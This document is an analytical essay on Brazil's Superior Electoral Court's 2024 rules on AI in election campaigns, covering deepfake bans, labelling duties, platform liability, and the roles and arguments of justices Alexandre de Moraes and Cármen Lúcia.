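# Alexandre de Moraes, Cármen Lúcia and the AI election policy of Brazil's Superior Electoral Court

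## The court, its two presidents and the AI rules of February 2024

The Superior Electoral Court (Tribunal Superior Eleitoral, or TSE) is Brazil's highest electoral authority. It runs elections, judges election disputes, and writes the rules that candidates must follow. On 27 February 2024, a little over seven months before Brazilians voted for mayors and city councillors, its judges adopted binding rules on artificial intelligence in election campaigns. Congress had passed no general law on AI at the time. The rules required campaigns to label images and sound made with AI, and banned them from using deepfakes at all. A candidate who broke the deepfake ban risked losing the candidacy, or the office if already elected.

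Alexandre de Moraes presided over the Superior Electoral Court (TSE) when it voted on the AI rules. Cármen Lúcia drafted the rules and took over the presidency before the election. Both are justices of the Supreme Federal Court (STF), Brazil's constitutional court, and held their TSE seats for that reason.

### A court that writes campaign rules

The TSE has seven judges. Three are STF justices and two come from the Superior Court of Justice, according to *Structure*, a page on the TSE's website. The President of the Republic picks the other two, who are lawyers, from six names put forward by the STF. Judges serve two-year terms, with a limit of two in a row. The seven elect their president and vice-president from among the STF justices, so the presidency passes from one STF justice to another as their time at the court ends.

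In Brazil, Congress passes the election statutes and the TSE fills in the detail, including rules on campaign advertising, through resolutions. The oldest basis for this is the Electoral Code, which dates from the military period. The Câmara dos Deputados, the lower house of Congress, keeps the current wording in *Lei nº 4.737, de 15 de julho de 1965* (1965). Article 23 lets the TSE issue whatever instructions it thinks suitable for carrying out the Code. Congress narrowed that power in 2021 by adding article 23-A, under which the court may regulate only matters that a statute specifically authorises and may not regulate the organisation of political parties.

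The TSE's specific authority to regulate online campaigning comes from Article 57-J of the Elections Law of 1997. In that article, Congress told the court to regulate the law's provisions on internet campaigning according to the technological tools that exist at each election. *Lei n.º 9.504/1997 (Lei das Eleições)* (1997), an annotated edition by the regional electoral court of Ceará (TRE-CE), dates the article to 2017. The provisions cover matters such as paid promotion of posts, anonymity and mailing lists. They do not mention AI, which is covered by the phrase about technological tools.

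Article 105 of the same law requires the TSE to hear the parties' representatives at a public hearing before it issues rules. It must publish the rules by 5 March of the election year, or they will not apply to that election. The rules may not restrict rights or create penalties different from those in the statute. The court held its hearing on 25 January 2024 and published the AI rules in the official gazette on 4 March.

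### Who presided and who drafted

Moraes was president of the TSE from 16 August 2022 until 3 June 2024, when Cármen Lúcia succeeded him. Under the internal rules of the TSE (2024), a president serves two years from taking office. Moraes left about ten weeks early because he had reached the maximum time a judge can serve at the court, according to Itabira Online, a local news site. Cármen Lúcia had held the presidency before, becoming the first woman to do so in 2012.

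Cármen Lúcia wrote the AI policy, although it dates from Moraes's presidency. In 2023 Moraes appointed her to study, draft and present the rules for the coming municipal elections, according to her report, which was printed with the resolution in the court's official gazette, the *Diário da Justiça Eletrônico do Tribunal Superior Eleitoral* (2024). The working group that assisted her included staff from her own office and from the presidency. She was then the court's vice-president, and Congresso em Foco, a Brazilian political news site, identified her as rapporteur of all twelve resolutions for the 2024 elections, the judge who drafts the texts and puts them to the full court for a vote.

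The other judges at that vote were Nunes Marques, Raul Araújo, Isabel Gallotti, Floriano de Azevedo Marques and André Ramos Tavares. The minutes in the TSE gazette record a majority decision with one partial dissent, from Azevedo Marques, who disagreed with a clause that stops campaigns from buying a rival's name as a search keyword. No judge dissented on the AI policy, which Cármen Lúcia wrote and the court approved with Moraes presiding.

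### Labels, and what needs none

The AI rules are in the TSE's *Resolução nº 23.732, de 27 de fevereiro de 2024* (2024), or Resolution 23.732. It amends Resolution 23.610 of 2019, which contains the standing rules on campaign advertising. The court inserted the AI provisions between existing articles, so they have numbers like 9-B and 9-C.

Near the end, the text defines "synthetic content" as an image, video, audio recording, text or virtual object that digital technology, including AI, has generated or significantly modified. A video that someone fakes by hand in ordinary editing software can therefore be synthetic content too.

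The labelling duty in article 9-B is narrower than this definition. It covers multimedia content in which a campaign has used AI to create, replace, omit, merge or overlay images or sounds, or to change their speed. It does not seem to cover text alone, so a candidate would not have to disclose that a chatbot had drafted a speech. When the duty applies, the campaign must disclose explicitly and prominently that the content is fabricated or manipulated, and which technology it used.

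In an audio piece, the notice comes at the start. On a still image, it appears as a watermark and is included in the audio description for blind voters. Video must meet both the audio and still-image requirements, and printed material needs a notice on every page or side where AI content appears.

Campaigns need no label when they adjust the quality of a picture or recording, produce logos, jingles and other elements of visual identity, or use customary marketing devices. The court's example of such a device is a montage that puts a candidate and a supporter into what looks like a single photograph. This last exemption is a little surprising, since the montage shows a meeting that may never have happened, but the court evidently treated it as a convention of Brazilian campaign leaflets.

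The same article covers chatbots and avatars. A campaign may use them to communicate with voters if it labels them, but it may not simulate a conversation with the candidate or any other real person. For example, an assistant that answers questions about a candidate's health policy is lawful if it is labelled as a machine and does not answer in the first person as the candidate.

If a campaign breaks the rules on labels or chatbots, the platform must immediately remove the content or stop the service, either on its own initiative or on a judge's order. The article also allows an investigation that could lead to the heavier penalties of article 9-C.

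### The two bans in article 9-C

Article 9-C opens with a general ban on manipulated falsehoods, whether or not they were made with AI. The ban applies only when content has been fabricated or manipulated, is used in campaign advertising to spread claims that are notoriously untrue or out of context, and could damage the balance of the contest or the integrity of the electoral process.

The ban on deepfakes, in the first paragraph of the article, drops most of those conditions. The TSE defines a deepfake as synthetic audio, video or both, digitally generated or manipulated to create, replace or alter the image or voice of a living, dead or fictitious person. Nobody may use one to harm or favour a candidacy. The content does not have to be false, so a cloned voice reading a candidate's real manifesto word for word is as unlawful as one confessing to an invented crime. Consent makes no difference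 either, because the ban applies "even with authorisation".

The definition covers only audio and video, so a still image of a rival made with AI is not a deepfake in this sense. It needs a label, and it is unlawful if it meets the test for manipulated falsehoods. The word "fictitious", however, broadens the definition. Read literally, it makes an AI video of an invented voter praising the mayor a deepfake. It is not obvious how this fits with article 9-B, which permits labelled avatars, and the judges did not explain it.

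The stated penalty for breaching either ban is *cassação*, in which the electoral courts cancel the candidate's registration or, after the election, the mandate. The basis for this penalty is that the resolution classes the breach as abuse of political power and misuse of the media. The resolution also calls for an investigation under the Electoral Code's criminal provision on false campaign videos. A judge who orders the removal of the content may also impose a fine, which article 57-D of the Elections Law sets at R$5,000 to R$30,000. The resolution contains little guidance on when a judge should choose a fine and when *cassação*.

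Suppose a candidate for mayor is preparing three pieces of advertising. The first is a portrait, which the campaign's designer brightens and sharpens with an AI tool. That is an adjustment of image quality and needs no label. The second is a picture of a rebuilt high street, with trees and a tram line that do not exist, which an image generator has produced to illustrate the candidate's plans. The campaign may use it, provided that a watermark tells voters that the scene is fabricated and what technology made it. (A video of the same street, with invented residents strolling about, would be a riskier choice because of the word "fictitious".)

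The third piece is a voice message. The candidate has lost their voice after a week of rallies, so the campaign clones it from old recordings to read a text the candidate wrote and approved. A notice at the start discloses the use of AI, but the message is still a deepfake, and sending it puts the candidacy at risk. None of these AI rules would have applied if the candidate had hired an actor to read the same text under the actor's own name.

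### What platforms must do

The rest of the AI policy concerns the companies that carry the content. The resolution calls them "application providers", which include social networks, video sites and search engines. Article 9-D requires any provider that lets users circulate political or electoral content to adopt and publish measures to prevent or reduce the spread of notoriously untrue or seriously decontextualised facts that could affect the integrity of the election. The provider must also have suitable terms of use and working channels for complaints, improve its recommendation systems and report on its results. In an election year, it must assess the effects of its services on the electoral process, including on political violence against women.

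It may not sell promotion for such falsehoods. When it detects one, or a user reports one, it must act immediately to end the promotion, the advertising income and access to the content, and then investigate the accounts involved. If the company has already carried a falsehood as a paid post, the electoral courts can make it distribute a correction to the same audience free of charge. The TSE bases these obligations on a "duty of care" and states that they apply even without notice from a judge.

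Article 9-E attaches liability. During the election period a platform is jointly liable, in civil and administrative law, if it fails to take down certain content and accounts immediately. The article names five cases:

- anti-democratic acts that match listed crimes in the Penal Code;
- notoriously untrue or seriously decontextualised facts that affect the integrity of the election, including voting and counting;
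- serious and immediate threats of violence against electoral staff and prosecutors or against court buildings;
- hate speech, including racism, homophobia and Nazi or fascist ideology;
- content fabricated or manipulated with digital technology, AI included, that does not comply with the labelling rules.

The AI item applies only to content without a correct label. A correctly labelled deepfake would still be illegal for the campaign that used it, but on this wording the platform would not be liable for leaving it up unless the content also fell under one of the other four items.

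Until then, Brazilian law had tied platform liability to court orders. Under article 57-B of the Elections Law, in the TRE-CE edition, a company that sells promotion is liable for damage from a promoted post only if it disobeys a specific order to remove it. Article 19 of the Marco Civil, Brazil's 2014 internet law, had a similar rule for users' posts in general. Article 9-E requires no order, so the platform has to recognise unlawful content itself, and quickly.

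### Enforcement across 5,569 municipalities

Election rules are hard to enforce in municipal elections because local judges police the advertising and 5,569 municipalities vote at once. A false video that a judge removes in one city can reappear in another the same afternoon. Under Article 9-F, when the full TSE has ruled on a falsehood about the voting machines, the electoral process or the electoral courts, local judges must apply that ruling to identical content and to copies edited to get past automatic detection. They can give a platform less than 24 hours to comply. To make this workable, the court committed to keeping a public database of its decisions, including those in which it refused to order a removal. The article does not cover falsehoods about candidates, which local judges continued to decide case by case.

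Other parts of the resolution have little to do with AI but affect how far manipulated content spreads. Platforms that sell political promotion must keep a searchable archive of the advertisements, including the amounts paid and the audiences targeted. Campaigns may pay to promote themselves but not to attack opponents, and no paid election advertising may run online from 48 hours before the vote until 24 hours after it. In elections for mayor of a state capital, a judge can require a data-protection report from a campaign that uses sensitive data or new technology to profile at least a tenth of the electorate for targeted messages.

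Article 3-C extends the AI rules' labelling duty and both bans to political and electoral content outside the campaign season, which in 2024 began on 16 August. A politician who posted a clone of their own voice in May to promote a run for mayor that was not yet official was breaking these rules.

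## Alexandre de Moraes's case for AI rules and platform liability

Cármen Lúcia drafted the AI rules, and Moraes argued for them in public. Most of his argument was about social media companies. He had been making it since 2022, and by early 2024 it included AI.

### From minimal intervention to the AI rules

Moraes became president of the TSE seven weeks before the general election of October 2022. In his inaugural speech, *Discurso de Posse na Presidência do Tribunal Superior Eleitoral* (Moraes, 2022), he promised that the electoral courts would interfere as little as possible with what candidates and voters said. He argued that the Constitution forbids censorship before publication but lets courts hold people liable afterwards for lies, insults and fraud. He said that when the electoral courts did intervene, they would be "swift, firm and implacable", above all against falsehoods from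 anonymous accounts, though he did not mention AI.

On 20 October 2022, ten days before the presidential run-off, the TSE adopted a resolution that gave platforms two hours to obey an order to remove electoral disinformation. The resolution targeted "the systematic production of misinformation" about the electoral process, according to *Brazil electoral authority warns against employing artificial intelligence in electoral campaigning*, a report on the legal news site JURIST. A platform's liability still began with a court order, which is the main difference from the 2024 rule.

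Moraes went further on 11 April 2023, three months after rioters had wrecked the buildings of Congress, the presidency and the STF. At a closed meeting with the presidents of the regional electoral courts, he said that platforms should fight Nazi, homophobic and anti-democratic posts as vigorously as they fight child abuse material and copyright violations. Itabira Online reported that he also proposed reversing the burden of proof, so that if there was doubt about a removed post, its author would have to prove that it was lawful. Platforms could then remove posts on suspicion, which is hard to reconcile with the minimal intervention he had promised eight months earlier.

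Moraes discussed AI when he opened the electoral courts' working year on 1 February 2024. He said companies should be liable for content that earns them money and that their algorithms push towards voters. He also wanted penalties for platforms that keep inauthentic accounts, refuse to take down hate speech at once or fail to warn users about AI content, according to Congresso em Foco (2024). He asked Congress for a general law and said that the TSE would make its own rules for that year's elections. A group of court staff and Federal Police officers would identify the people spreading falsehoods.

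In the week of the TSE's vote, Moraes told new law students at the University of São Paulo, where he teaches, that someone could use AI to change his words and lip movements in the conversation they were having. Before he could prove that he had never said it, "millions and millions" of people would have seen the clip, and nobody would be held responsible. *Temos de ficar alertas e fortalecer a democracia* (2024), from the Faculdade de Direito da USP, reports that he proposed a law with a single article stating that what is forbidden in the real world is forbidden in the virtual world.

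Days later, after the court had adopted the rules, he warned candidates that they could lose their registration or mandate for using AI to attack opponents, JURIST reported.

On 12 March 2024 Moraes created the Integrated Center for Confronting Disinformation and Defending Democracy (CIEDDE) at the TSE. Under Portaria 180, the ordinance that set it up (TSE, 2024), the court's president chairs the centre and its other members are TSE officials and judges. The Prosecutor-General's office, the Ministry of Justice, the bar association and the telecommunications agency are invited to take part, and the president may also invite platforms. The centre's tasks include getting platforms to comply with the AI rules and helping the regional courts with deepfakes. The ordinance doesn't give it the power to order removals.

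### Populism, algorithms and the voter's will

*Democracia e redes sociais* (Moraes, 2025), the thesis that won Moraes a full professorship at São Paulo, develops the argument at book length. In the subtitle, he calls his opponent "extremist digital populism". The book covers foreign and Brazilian law on disinformation and the constitutional protection of speech and the vote, then the use of social networks against democracy. It ends with the electoral courts' response, where Moraes defends the October 2022 resolution. No chapter title mentions AI, but the appendix includes the February 2024 rules.

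A shorter version is the speech he gave in Lisbon on 28 June 2024, three and a half weeks after leaving the TSE. The occasion was an annual legal forum hosted by Gilmar Mendes, a fellow STF justice. (AI regulation was still a cause of both men at the forum of June 2026, according to Correio Braziliense (2026).)

Moraes (2024) told the forum that political groups have long endangered democracy by exploiting economic frustration and turning democracy into demagogy. He described two newer developments. Constitutional courts became an obstacle to these groups after 1945, so the groups treat judges as the enemy. Social media has also given them "an atomic bomb of communication."

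He explained the mechanism with a shopping example. A person who searches once for a red car keeps seeing ads for red cars, because the company has stored the search and sells access to that person. Political groups, he argued, learned to do the same with people who search for abortion or guns, sending them accurate information at first and then falsehoods about an opponent. The voter feels free but reads whatever comes at the top of the list, and nobody outside the company knows what put it there. Moraes calls this capturing the voter's will, though he cited no study of how many votes it changes.

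AI is a small part of Moraes's argument. In Lisbon he mentioned it once, with approval, as the filter that removes child abuse material. In São Paulo he described it as another way to distort voters' choices, alongside false speech and hate speech. His case for AI rules therefore depends heavily on his case against platforms.

The principle that online and offline conduct should follow the same rules also supports only part of the AI policy. It supports banning a faked confession, since attributing invented words to a rival is wrong in a leaflet too, but it does not explain why authorised voice clones are banned when hiring an actor is lawful. To justify that ban, Moraes would need the argument he made to the students, that a convincing fake does its damage before anyone can correct it. Even that argument is weak when the candidate approved the clip and nothing in it is false.

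### The 93% story

Moraes's evidence that platforms could do more is a conversation. In meetings with technology companies, he said in Lisbon, he had asked how they dealt with child abuse material. They replied that AI removes 93% of it before anyone "likes" it. The other 7% might be scientific research or debate, so within two hours it goes to a panel of people. He asked whether they could treat Nazi, racist, misogynistic and anti-democratic messages in the same way. They could, they said, given objective criteria, but several would do so only if every competitor did, because hatred makes money. (So do cute animals, apparently.)

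He repeated the story when he voted in the STF's case on platform liability on 12 June 2025. Marinho's (2025) newspaper report of the session, *Moraes*, dates the meeting to 2025, although Moraes had already told the story in 2024. In this version the 93% seems to cover pornography and copyright as well. He named no company in Lisbon and cited no document, so the figure is best treated as an anecdote.

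Even if it is right, it measures speed. It does not reveal how much illegal material the filters miss, or how many lawful posts they remove by mistake, and for political speech the mistakes matter a great deal. Suppose users publish a million political posts, of which 10,000 are unlawful. A filter that catches 93% of the unlawful posts and wrongly flags only 2% of the rest would remove 9,300 unlawful posts and 19,800 lawful ones. (These numbers are invented, but the problem arises whenever unlawful posts are a small share of the total.)

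Moraes answers that the criteria can be objective. He said that everyone knows what Nazism is, and that for anti-democratic acts a platform can use the definitions in criminal law. This is plausible for the clearest cases. But his Lisbon examples were hate speech and attacks on democracy, while article 9-E of the TSE's rules also makes platforms liable for "notoriously untrue" claims that affect the integrity of the election. In the same speech he said that nobody wanted to define what is true news and what is fake, and he called the suggestion fake news. He then said that the TSE's resolutions already provided for what he was proposing. That is an incomplete description of article 9-E, because a platform cannot remove notorious untruths without deciding what is untrue.

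Some electoral falsehoods do come close to his model. A post with the wrong voting date is easy to check. When the TSE has already ruled on a claim about the voting machines, a platform can search for copies, much as it matches known abuse images. A new allegation is harder to check because its truth may depend on documents the platform has never seen. In Moraes's own example of the altered lips, if the victim needs time to prove that the recording is fake, a moderator who has never met the victim can hardly know it immediately.

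### What the warehouse owner knows

In Lisbon, Moraes argued that ordinary civil liability is enough to deal with platforms that earn money from hate speech and direct their algorithms to spread it faster. He rejected platforms' description of themselves as mere depositories of other people's information. He compared such platforms to a warehouse owner who finds out that a tenant has set up a cocaine laboratory and, a month later, amends the lease to charge 10% more. The owner is not liable while unaware of the laboratory, but becomes responsible by charging more after finding out.

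The analogy works well against the claim that platforms are neutral. The company itself ranks and recommends posts, and a landlord who put up signs pointing to the laboratory would be in worse trouble than one who only collected rent. The analogy also fits paid promotion, where the company has a contract for the particular post.

The analogy is weaker for ordinary posts. The owner in the story knows about one laboratory and raises the rent because of it. A platform knows only in general that some of its millions of posts are unlawful, and it earns advertising money from lawful and unlawful posts alike. If general knowledge and profit were enough for liability, every large platform would be liable for every unlawful post it hosts. Article 9-E also omits Moraes's condition that the owner knows about the wrongdoing, and requires immediate removal whether or not the company knew of the post.

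Basing liability on knowledge can discourage platforms from reviewing what users post. Poffo, Archegas and Furtado (2024), in *Desafios na regulação de big techs*, recount two American cases from the 1990s. In 1991 a court found the online service CompuServe not liable for a user's content because it did not review posts. In 1995 another court held its competitor Prodigy liable because it did moderate them. This gave companies a reason to stop reviewing posts, and Congress responded in 1996 with section 230, which shields platforms from most liability for users' posts. Moraes's warehouse owner has the same incentive never to visit the warehouse. A duty to inspect would remove that incentive, but it needs more justification than the warehouse analogy provides.

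### A resolution against a statute

Article 9-E also had a legal problem, because it made platforms liable without the court order required by article 19 of the Marco Civil, an Act of Congress. Costa argues in *O uso da inteligência artificial na propaganda eleitoral brasileira* that the two rules conflict and that platforms are now liable for content no judge has found false. He quotes the legal scholar Teffé, who doubts that a TSE resolution is the right instrument for such a change. Article 19 allows for "legal provisions to the contrary", but it is doubtful that this phrase covers a rule the TSE wrote itself.

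A related complaint is that the TSE was legislating. The Instituto Sivis makes this complaint in *Protegendo o oásis enquanto aprendemos a usá-lo* (2024), written with the lawyer André Marsiglia as legal consultant. The institute accepts that deepfakes and disinformation are legitimate concerns, but objects that the TSE regulated them itself instead of leaving them to Congress, which had bills on AI and on platforms before it. It argues that a debate in Congress might have led to deepfakes being regulated rather than banned.

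The TSE formally justified the resolution in its preamble by citing its statutory powers to make election rules. Moraes's political argument was that Congress should act but elections could not wait. He asked for a statute in February 2024 and told the Lisbon audience that the bill in Congress had the same aims as the TSE's rules.

This answer is stronger for the AI provisions than for platform liability. No statute dealt specifically with campaign deepfakes, and the TSE's mandate to regulate internet campaigning extends to new technology. But Congress had already set a liability rule in 2014, so the court was replacing that rule with one it preferred, not filling a gap. The limits in article 105 also make it harder to defend liability without a court order as merely filling in detail.

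### Over-removal and Google's exit

Instituto Sivis also predicted that platforms would remove lawful posts to protect themselves. It called this outsourced censorship, because companies with no legal training would be doing the work of police and judges. It expected the harm to fall mainly on small publishers. By its count, about 3,000 of Brazil's municipalities have no local news outlet, so residents depend on social media and on independent journalists who cannot afford a lawsuit. It advised using article 9-E only in exceptional cases and repealing it after the election.

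In his 2025 vote, Moraes replied that the issue was liability for "criminal abuse" of expression and that nobody was proposing to limit expression itself. That addresses criminal posts, but critics worry that nervous companies will also remove lawful posts they mistake for unlawful ones. Moraes's own account of copyright supports the critics. He said in Lisbon that platforms police copyright because they are terrified of damages worth millions. If fear of damages makes them remove more, it will do so in doubtful cases too.

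In April 2024 Google announced that it would stop carrying political advertising in Brazil from May, citing the TSE's new rules, according to Itabira Online (2024). Moraes said in Lisbon that voters who searched for one candidate on Google would get paid results for a rival, which he called informational electoral fraud. The TSE banned this practice in February, and Google's withdrawal in May also covered political advertising that was still lawful.

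Google's withdrawal shows that the rules could lead a company to stop offering a lawful service. It is weaker evidence that platforms would delete lawful posts, since Google only stopped selling advertisements. Instituto Sivis linked the platforms' withdrawal from paid political promotion to the resolution's article on such advertising, which it thought defined political content broadly enough to cover journalism. Article 9-E may therefore have had little to do with the withdrawal.

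### The judge of the fake news inquiry

Some of the distrust was about Moraes himself. Since 2019 he had led the STF's "fake news inquiry", an investigation into falsehoods and threats against the court's own members. Dias Toffoli, then the STF's president, opened it without a request from prosecutors and picked Moraes to run it. The STF upheld the inquiry in 2020 by ten votes to one, with Marco Aurélio Mello dissenting on the grounds that starting criminal investigations is the job of prosecutors, not judges. Critics of the TSE's rules could add that a judge investigating online attacks on his own court was now presiding over another court as it restricted online speech.

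In Lisbon, Moraes did not discuss the inquiry, but he explained how he saw such attacks. He said populists try to co-opt a supreme court or change its membership, and if neither works they confront it. In Brazil, he said, they confronted the court, threatening the justices and their families, and the judiciary responded within the constitutional rules. This explains why the court felt it had to act, but not why one of the people under attack should direct the investigation. The objection is weaker for the AI rules, because Cármen Lúcia drafted them, seven judges voted on them, and Moraes had left the TSE ten weeks before the campaign began.

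### What the STF decided in 2025

The dispute over article 19 reached the STF through two cases, one about a fake Facebook profile and one about an online group that mocked a teacher. Moraes voted for platform liability. He said that self-regulation had failed and that the networks had let rioters broadcast their crimes all day on 8 January 2023. He thought companies that rank, promote and monetise content should have the same liability as traditional media.

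Marinho reports that André Mendonça also compared social networks to the press, but concluded that they should be protected from restrictions as the press is. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF, 2025), a US digital-rights group, rejected Moraes's comparison. It argued that a newspaper creates or buys each item it publishes, while a platform uses algorithms to sort huge numbers of other people's posts. It said that applying media liability to private messaging, as Moraes also wanted, would endanger privacy and encryption.

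On 26 June 2025 the court held article 19 partly unconstitutional, by eight votes to three. The dissenters were Mendonça, Edson Fachin and Nunes Marques, who had sat on the TSE when it adopted article 9-E without a dissent on that point. The STF's *Responsabilidade de plataformas digitais por conteúdo de terceiros* (2025), its summary of the ruling, distinguishes several kinds of content:

| Content | When the platform becomes liable |
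|---|---|
| Crimes and unlawful acts in general | If it leaves the post up after a complaint |
| Defamation and other crimes against honour | If it disobeys a court order |
| Paid promotion and artificial bot networks | Without a complaint, unless it proves that it acted diligently and in reasonable time |
| Listed grave crimes, such as terrorism, racism, child abuse and attacks on democracy | Without a complaint, if its preventive or removal measures are systematically inadequate |
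| Email, closed video meetings and private messages | If it disobeys a court order |

*From Shield to Scrutiny* (Massaro and Reis, 2025) notes that the Marco Civil already had an exception for intimate images published without consent. The STF's general rule extended that exception's model, in which liability follows a complaint, to unlawful content in general.

The ruling fits the warehouse story better than article 9-E does, because a complaint gives the platform the same knowledge the landlord had, and a platform that sells promotion for a post has dealt with that particular post. For the listed crimes, which do not include falsehood as such, a single missed post is not enough to make the platform liable.

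Moraes did not get media-style liability for private messages, but he got something close to his 2023 proposal on the burden of proof. If a platform removes a post under the grave-crimes rule, its author can ask a court to restore it but has to show that it was lawful. The author gets no compensation from the platform even after winning.

The justices answered the accusation that they were legislating much as Moraes had. Luís Roberto Barroso, then the STF's president, denied that the court was taking over Congress's role, saying that judges needed criteria to decide the cases before them. The ruling applies only until Congress passes a new law. The court also exempted electoral legislation and the TSE's rules from its new scheme. Article 9-E therefore remained in force, but the exemption does not settle whether the TSE had the power to adopt it in 2024.

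Itabira Online reported that the STF settled the final wording on 17 June 2026 and gave platforms 60 days to comply. The text, set out in *Proposta consolidada Ministro Dias Toffoli*, adds a defence to the general rule. A platform that has examined a complaint carefully is not liable if it shows reasonable doubt about whether the post was unlawful. The exemption for the TSE's rules remains, and article 9-E, as the TSE wrote it in 2024, has no such defence.

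## Cármen Lúcia as author of the rules and president during the 2024 elections

The draft on campaign advertising that the TSE opened to public comment in January 2024 contained no ban on deepfakes. Its main AI article required campaigns to label content they had fabricated or manipulated with digital technology. It also barred them from using such content to spread known falsehoods that could upset the contest or the integrity of the election. Under that text, a candidate could have published a labelled clone of their own voice, provided the words were true.

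### From the draft to the vote

The deepfake ban came from a proposal the court received around its public hearing of 25 January. The TSE's *Análise de Contribuições* (2024) is a table that puts the draft beside the proposals and records Cármen Lúcia's decision on each, without giving reasons. It shows that she accepted an unnamed contributor's proposal to prohibit synthetic human images and voices in campaign audio and video.

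She also accepted a limit on chatbots. The proposal would have restricted a candidate's chatbot to pre-programmed answers and banned chatbots that use a large language model to stand in for the candidate. The final rule kept the idea that a machine must not pose as the candidate, but dropped the requirement for pre-programmed answers. "Accept" in the table therefore seems to mean that she agreed with the idea, but not always with the wording. That may explain an alarming entry, in which she accepted a proposal to remove synthetic content that refers negatively to the electoral courts, even if nobody had requested its removal. Taken literally, the proposal would have covered an AI-made cartoon mocking the TSE, but Resolution 23.732 has no such clause.

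Cármen Lúcia rejected three proposals from other contributors. One would have allowed deepfakes that opened with a prominent warning, and another would have banned all AI content except adjustments to picture and sound quality. The third would have banned AI in attacks on opponents but allowed it for self-promotion.

She treated proposals based on consent similarly. She rejected one that would have banned AI content only where the people shown had not authorised it. She partly accepted another that would have banned using the image or voice of anyone, living or dead, without express permission. The final rule also covers the living and the dead, but it applies with or without permission.

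The most demanding proposal would have classed AI in campaign advertising as a high-risk activity. Campaigns would have had to prepare a risk assessment and deliver it to the TSE at least 90 days before the election period. The court could then have demanded changes, and candidates who did not comply could not have run the advertising. She rejected this too. Someone running for a small-town council with a phone and a free app probably could not have complied, and the court probably could not have read all the assessments.

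The draft required platforms to act after "notification" that a promoted post was unlawful. At least eight proposals would have required a judge's order first, which was the model in the Marco Civil. Cármen Lúcia rejected them all. She accepted another proposal that extended the duty from promoted posts to ordinary ones, and one that put removal before investigation. The liability rule that critics later attacked was therefore a deliberate choice.

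She presented the result to the court on 27 February. Her slides, the TSE's *Instruções para as Eleições 2024* (2024), cover AI on a single slide, which lists the labels, the limits on chatbots and an "absolute prohibition" on deepfakes. "Absolute" slightly overstates the rule, which does not seem to cover a broadcaster that shows a fake to expose it rather than to harm or favour a candidacy.

### Why consent does not count

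The slides give no reason why consent makes no difference. A reasonable argument is that consent protects the person whose voice or face a campaign copies, while voters have not agreed to the copy and usually cannot tell whether that person has.

Ignoring consent also makes the judge's work easier. Suppose a campaign posts a synthetic video of a popular singer endorsing the mayor, and a rival complains a week before the vote. If consent were a defence, the judge would have to find out whether the singer agreed, whether the agreement covered these words and whether the signature was genuine. If the singer were dead, the judge would also have to decide which relative could agree on their behalf. Under the ban, the judge has to decide only whether the clip is synthetic and whether it helps or harms a candidacy, which should make rulings faster and more uniform.

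Ignoring consent saves little time, however, when a deepfake attacks a candidate. A candidate shown confessing to a crime in a fake recording did not consent to it and will quickly say so. The judge still has to decide whether the recording is fake, which is harder. Ignoring consent mostly speeds up cases about flattering deepfakes, which are less likely to hurt anyone.

A better argument for the ban is that labels can be removed. The notice on an audio clip comes at the start, so anyone can cut it before forwarding the clip on WhatsApp. A voter who receives the shortened clip has no way to tell an approved clone from a forgery. If no campaign may use clones, neither should be circulating. Approved clones would also get voters used to hearing candidates' synthetic voices, which could make them less suspicious of a forged one.

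The rule also makes some honest uses unlawful, with the same stated penalty as for a forged confession. A candidate who can no longer speak because of illness cannot campaign with a synthetic copy of their own voice. Even a generic computer voice is risky, because the definition includes the voices of fictitious people. A candidate with no money for a studio cannot generate a video from a photograph and a script. The loss of translation matters less than it would in many countries, because the Electoral Code already requires campaign advertising to be in the national language.

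The court could have made a narrower exception, letting candidates clone only their own voices after filing a signed authorisation with the local judge. That would have helped the candidate who cannot speak and still excluded the singer. It would not have solved the problem of the missing label, so the choice depends on how often voters would meet unlabelled clips, which nobody knew in February 2024.

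The ban looks odd beside Cármen Lúcia's record on free expression. A magazine profile, Justiça & Cidadania's *Única mulha na Suprema Corte brasileira, Cármen Lúcia completa 18 anos* (2024), describes the vote with which she led the STF to abolish prior authorisation for biographies. She summed up her position with a Brazilian children's retort, "cala a boca já morreu", roughly "shut up is dead". That decision expanded what people may publish by allowing biographies their subjects had refused to authorise. The deepfake rule restricts it, banning a video even when the person portrayed has given permission. Both positions make sense if the interests of readers and voters outweigh those of the person portrayed.

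### The speech of 3 June 2024

President Lula and the heads of both houses of Congress attended Cármen Lúcia's inauguration as president of the TSE. According to a state news agency report carried by the news site Brasil de Fato, she called the spread of lies on social networks a "tyrannical affront" to democracies and promised not to tolerate abuses. She said that the "algorithm of hate" sits down at everyone's table, and that lies stir up hatred and violence, which seem insurmountable but are not.

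Press versions of the speech differ. Correio da Manhã (2024) reports that she called digital lies an affront to democracies, without the word "tyrannical", and an instrument of cowards and egoists. It also reports her saying that the freedom of serious and responsible information is an effective remedy for "the virus of lies". A TSE guide for journalists, for which she wrote a foreword, gives that line in slightly different words. The versions agree in substance, but it is less certain that she said "tyrannical".

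She praised Moraes for "firm and rigorous" work in 2022 and called it decisive for holding safe elections while anti-democrats tried to break the republic's institutions. An editorial in Correio Braziliense (2024) took her promise to fight "the digital lie" as a continuation of his approach.

Cármen Lúcia and Moraes spoke about lies in similar terms in many respects. Moraes had also called liars cowards in his 2022 inaugural speech, for hiding in the "cowardly anonymity" of social networks, as Brasil de Fato quotes him. Both judges said that somebody profits from the lies, but they emphasized different remedies. Moraes spoke mostly of filters, liability and punishment. In the passages that the press quoted, Cármen Lúcia described hatred as something that enters people's homes and reliable information as the cure, and she did not mention AI. Her language was milder, but she had written the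 rule that required platforms to remove content without a court order.

### Complaints, agreements and the work of CIEDDE

The TSE's work against disinformation that year followed its *Plano Estratégico Eleições 2024* (2024). The plan had five projects under three aims: educating the public, finding false content quickly and coordinating with other institutions. In it, the court promised special attention to the misuse of AI, but only the project on training court staff had an objective that mentioned AI.

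The programme was administrative and could not punish anyone. It covered falsehoods about candidates and parties only if they threatened the integrity of the election itself, so an ordinary deepfake of a candidate for mayor was outside its formal scope. But its definition of disinformation was very broad and included inaccurate or sensationalist content, even if nobody intended to deceive. This breadth mattered mainly because the court, besides using the definition for teaching, passed complaints to platforms, which could be liable under article 9-E if they left certain posts up.

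Voters complained through an online form, the Electoral Disinformation Alert System (SIADE). The TSE's *Integrated Center for Confronting Disinformation and Defending Democracy* describes how CIEDDE handled the complaints. If there were signs of a crime, it called in prosecutors and the Federal Police at once. Otherwise it checked whether the TSE had already ruled on the matter, and sent local falsehoods to the regional electoral court (TRE). It also informed the platform, which had two hours to report its response. If the platform removed the post, CIEDDE closed the case.

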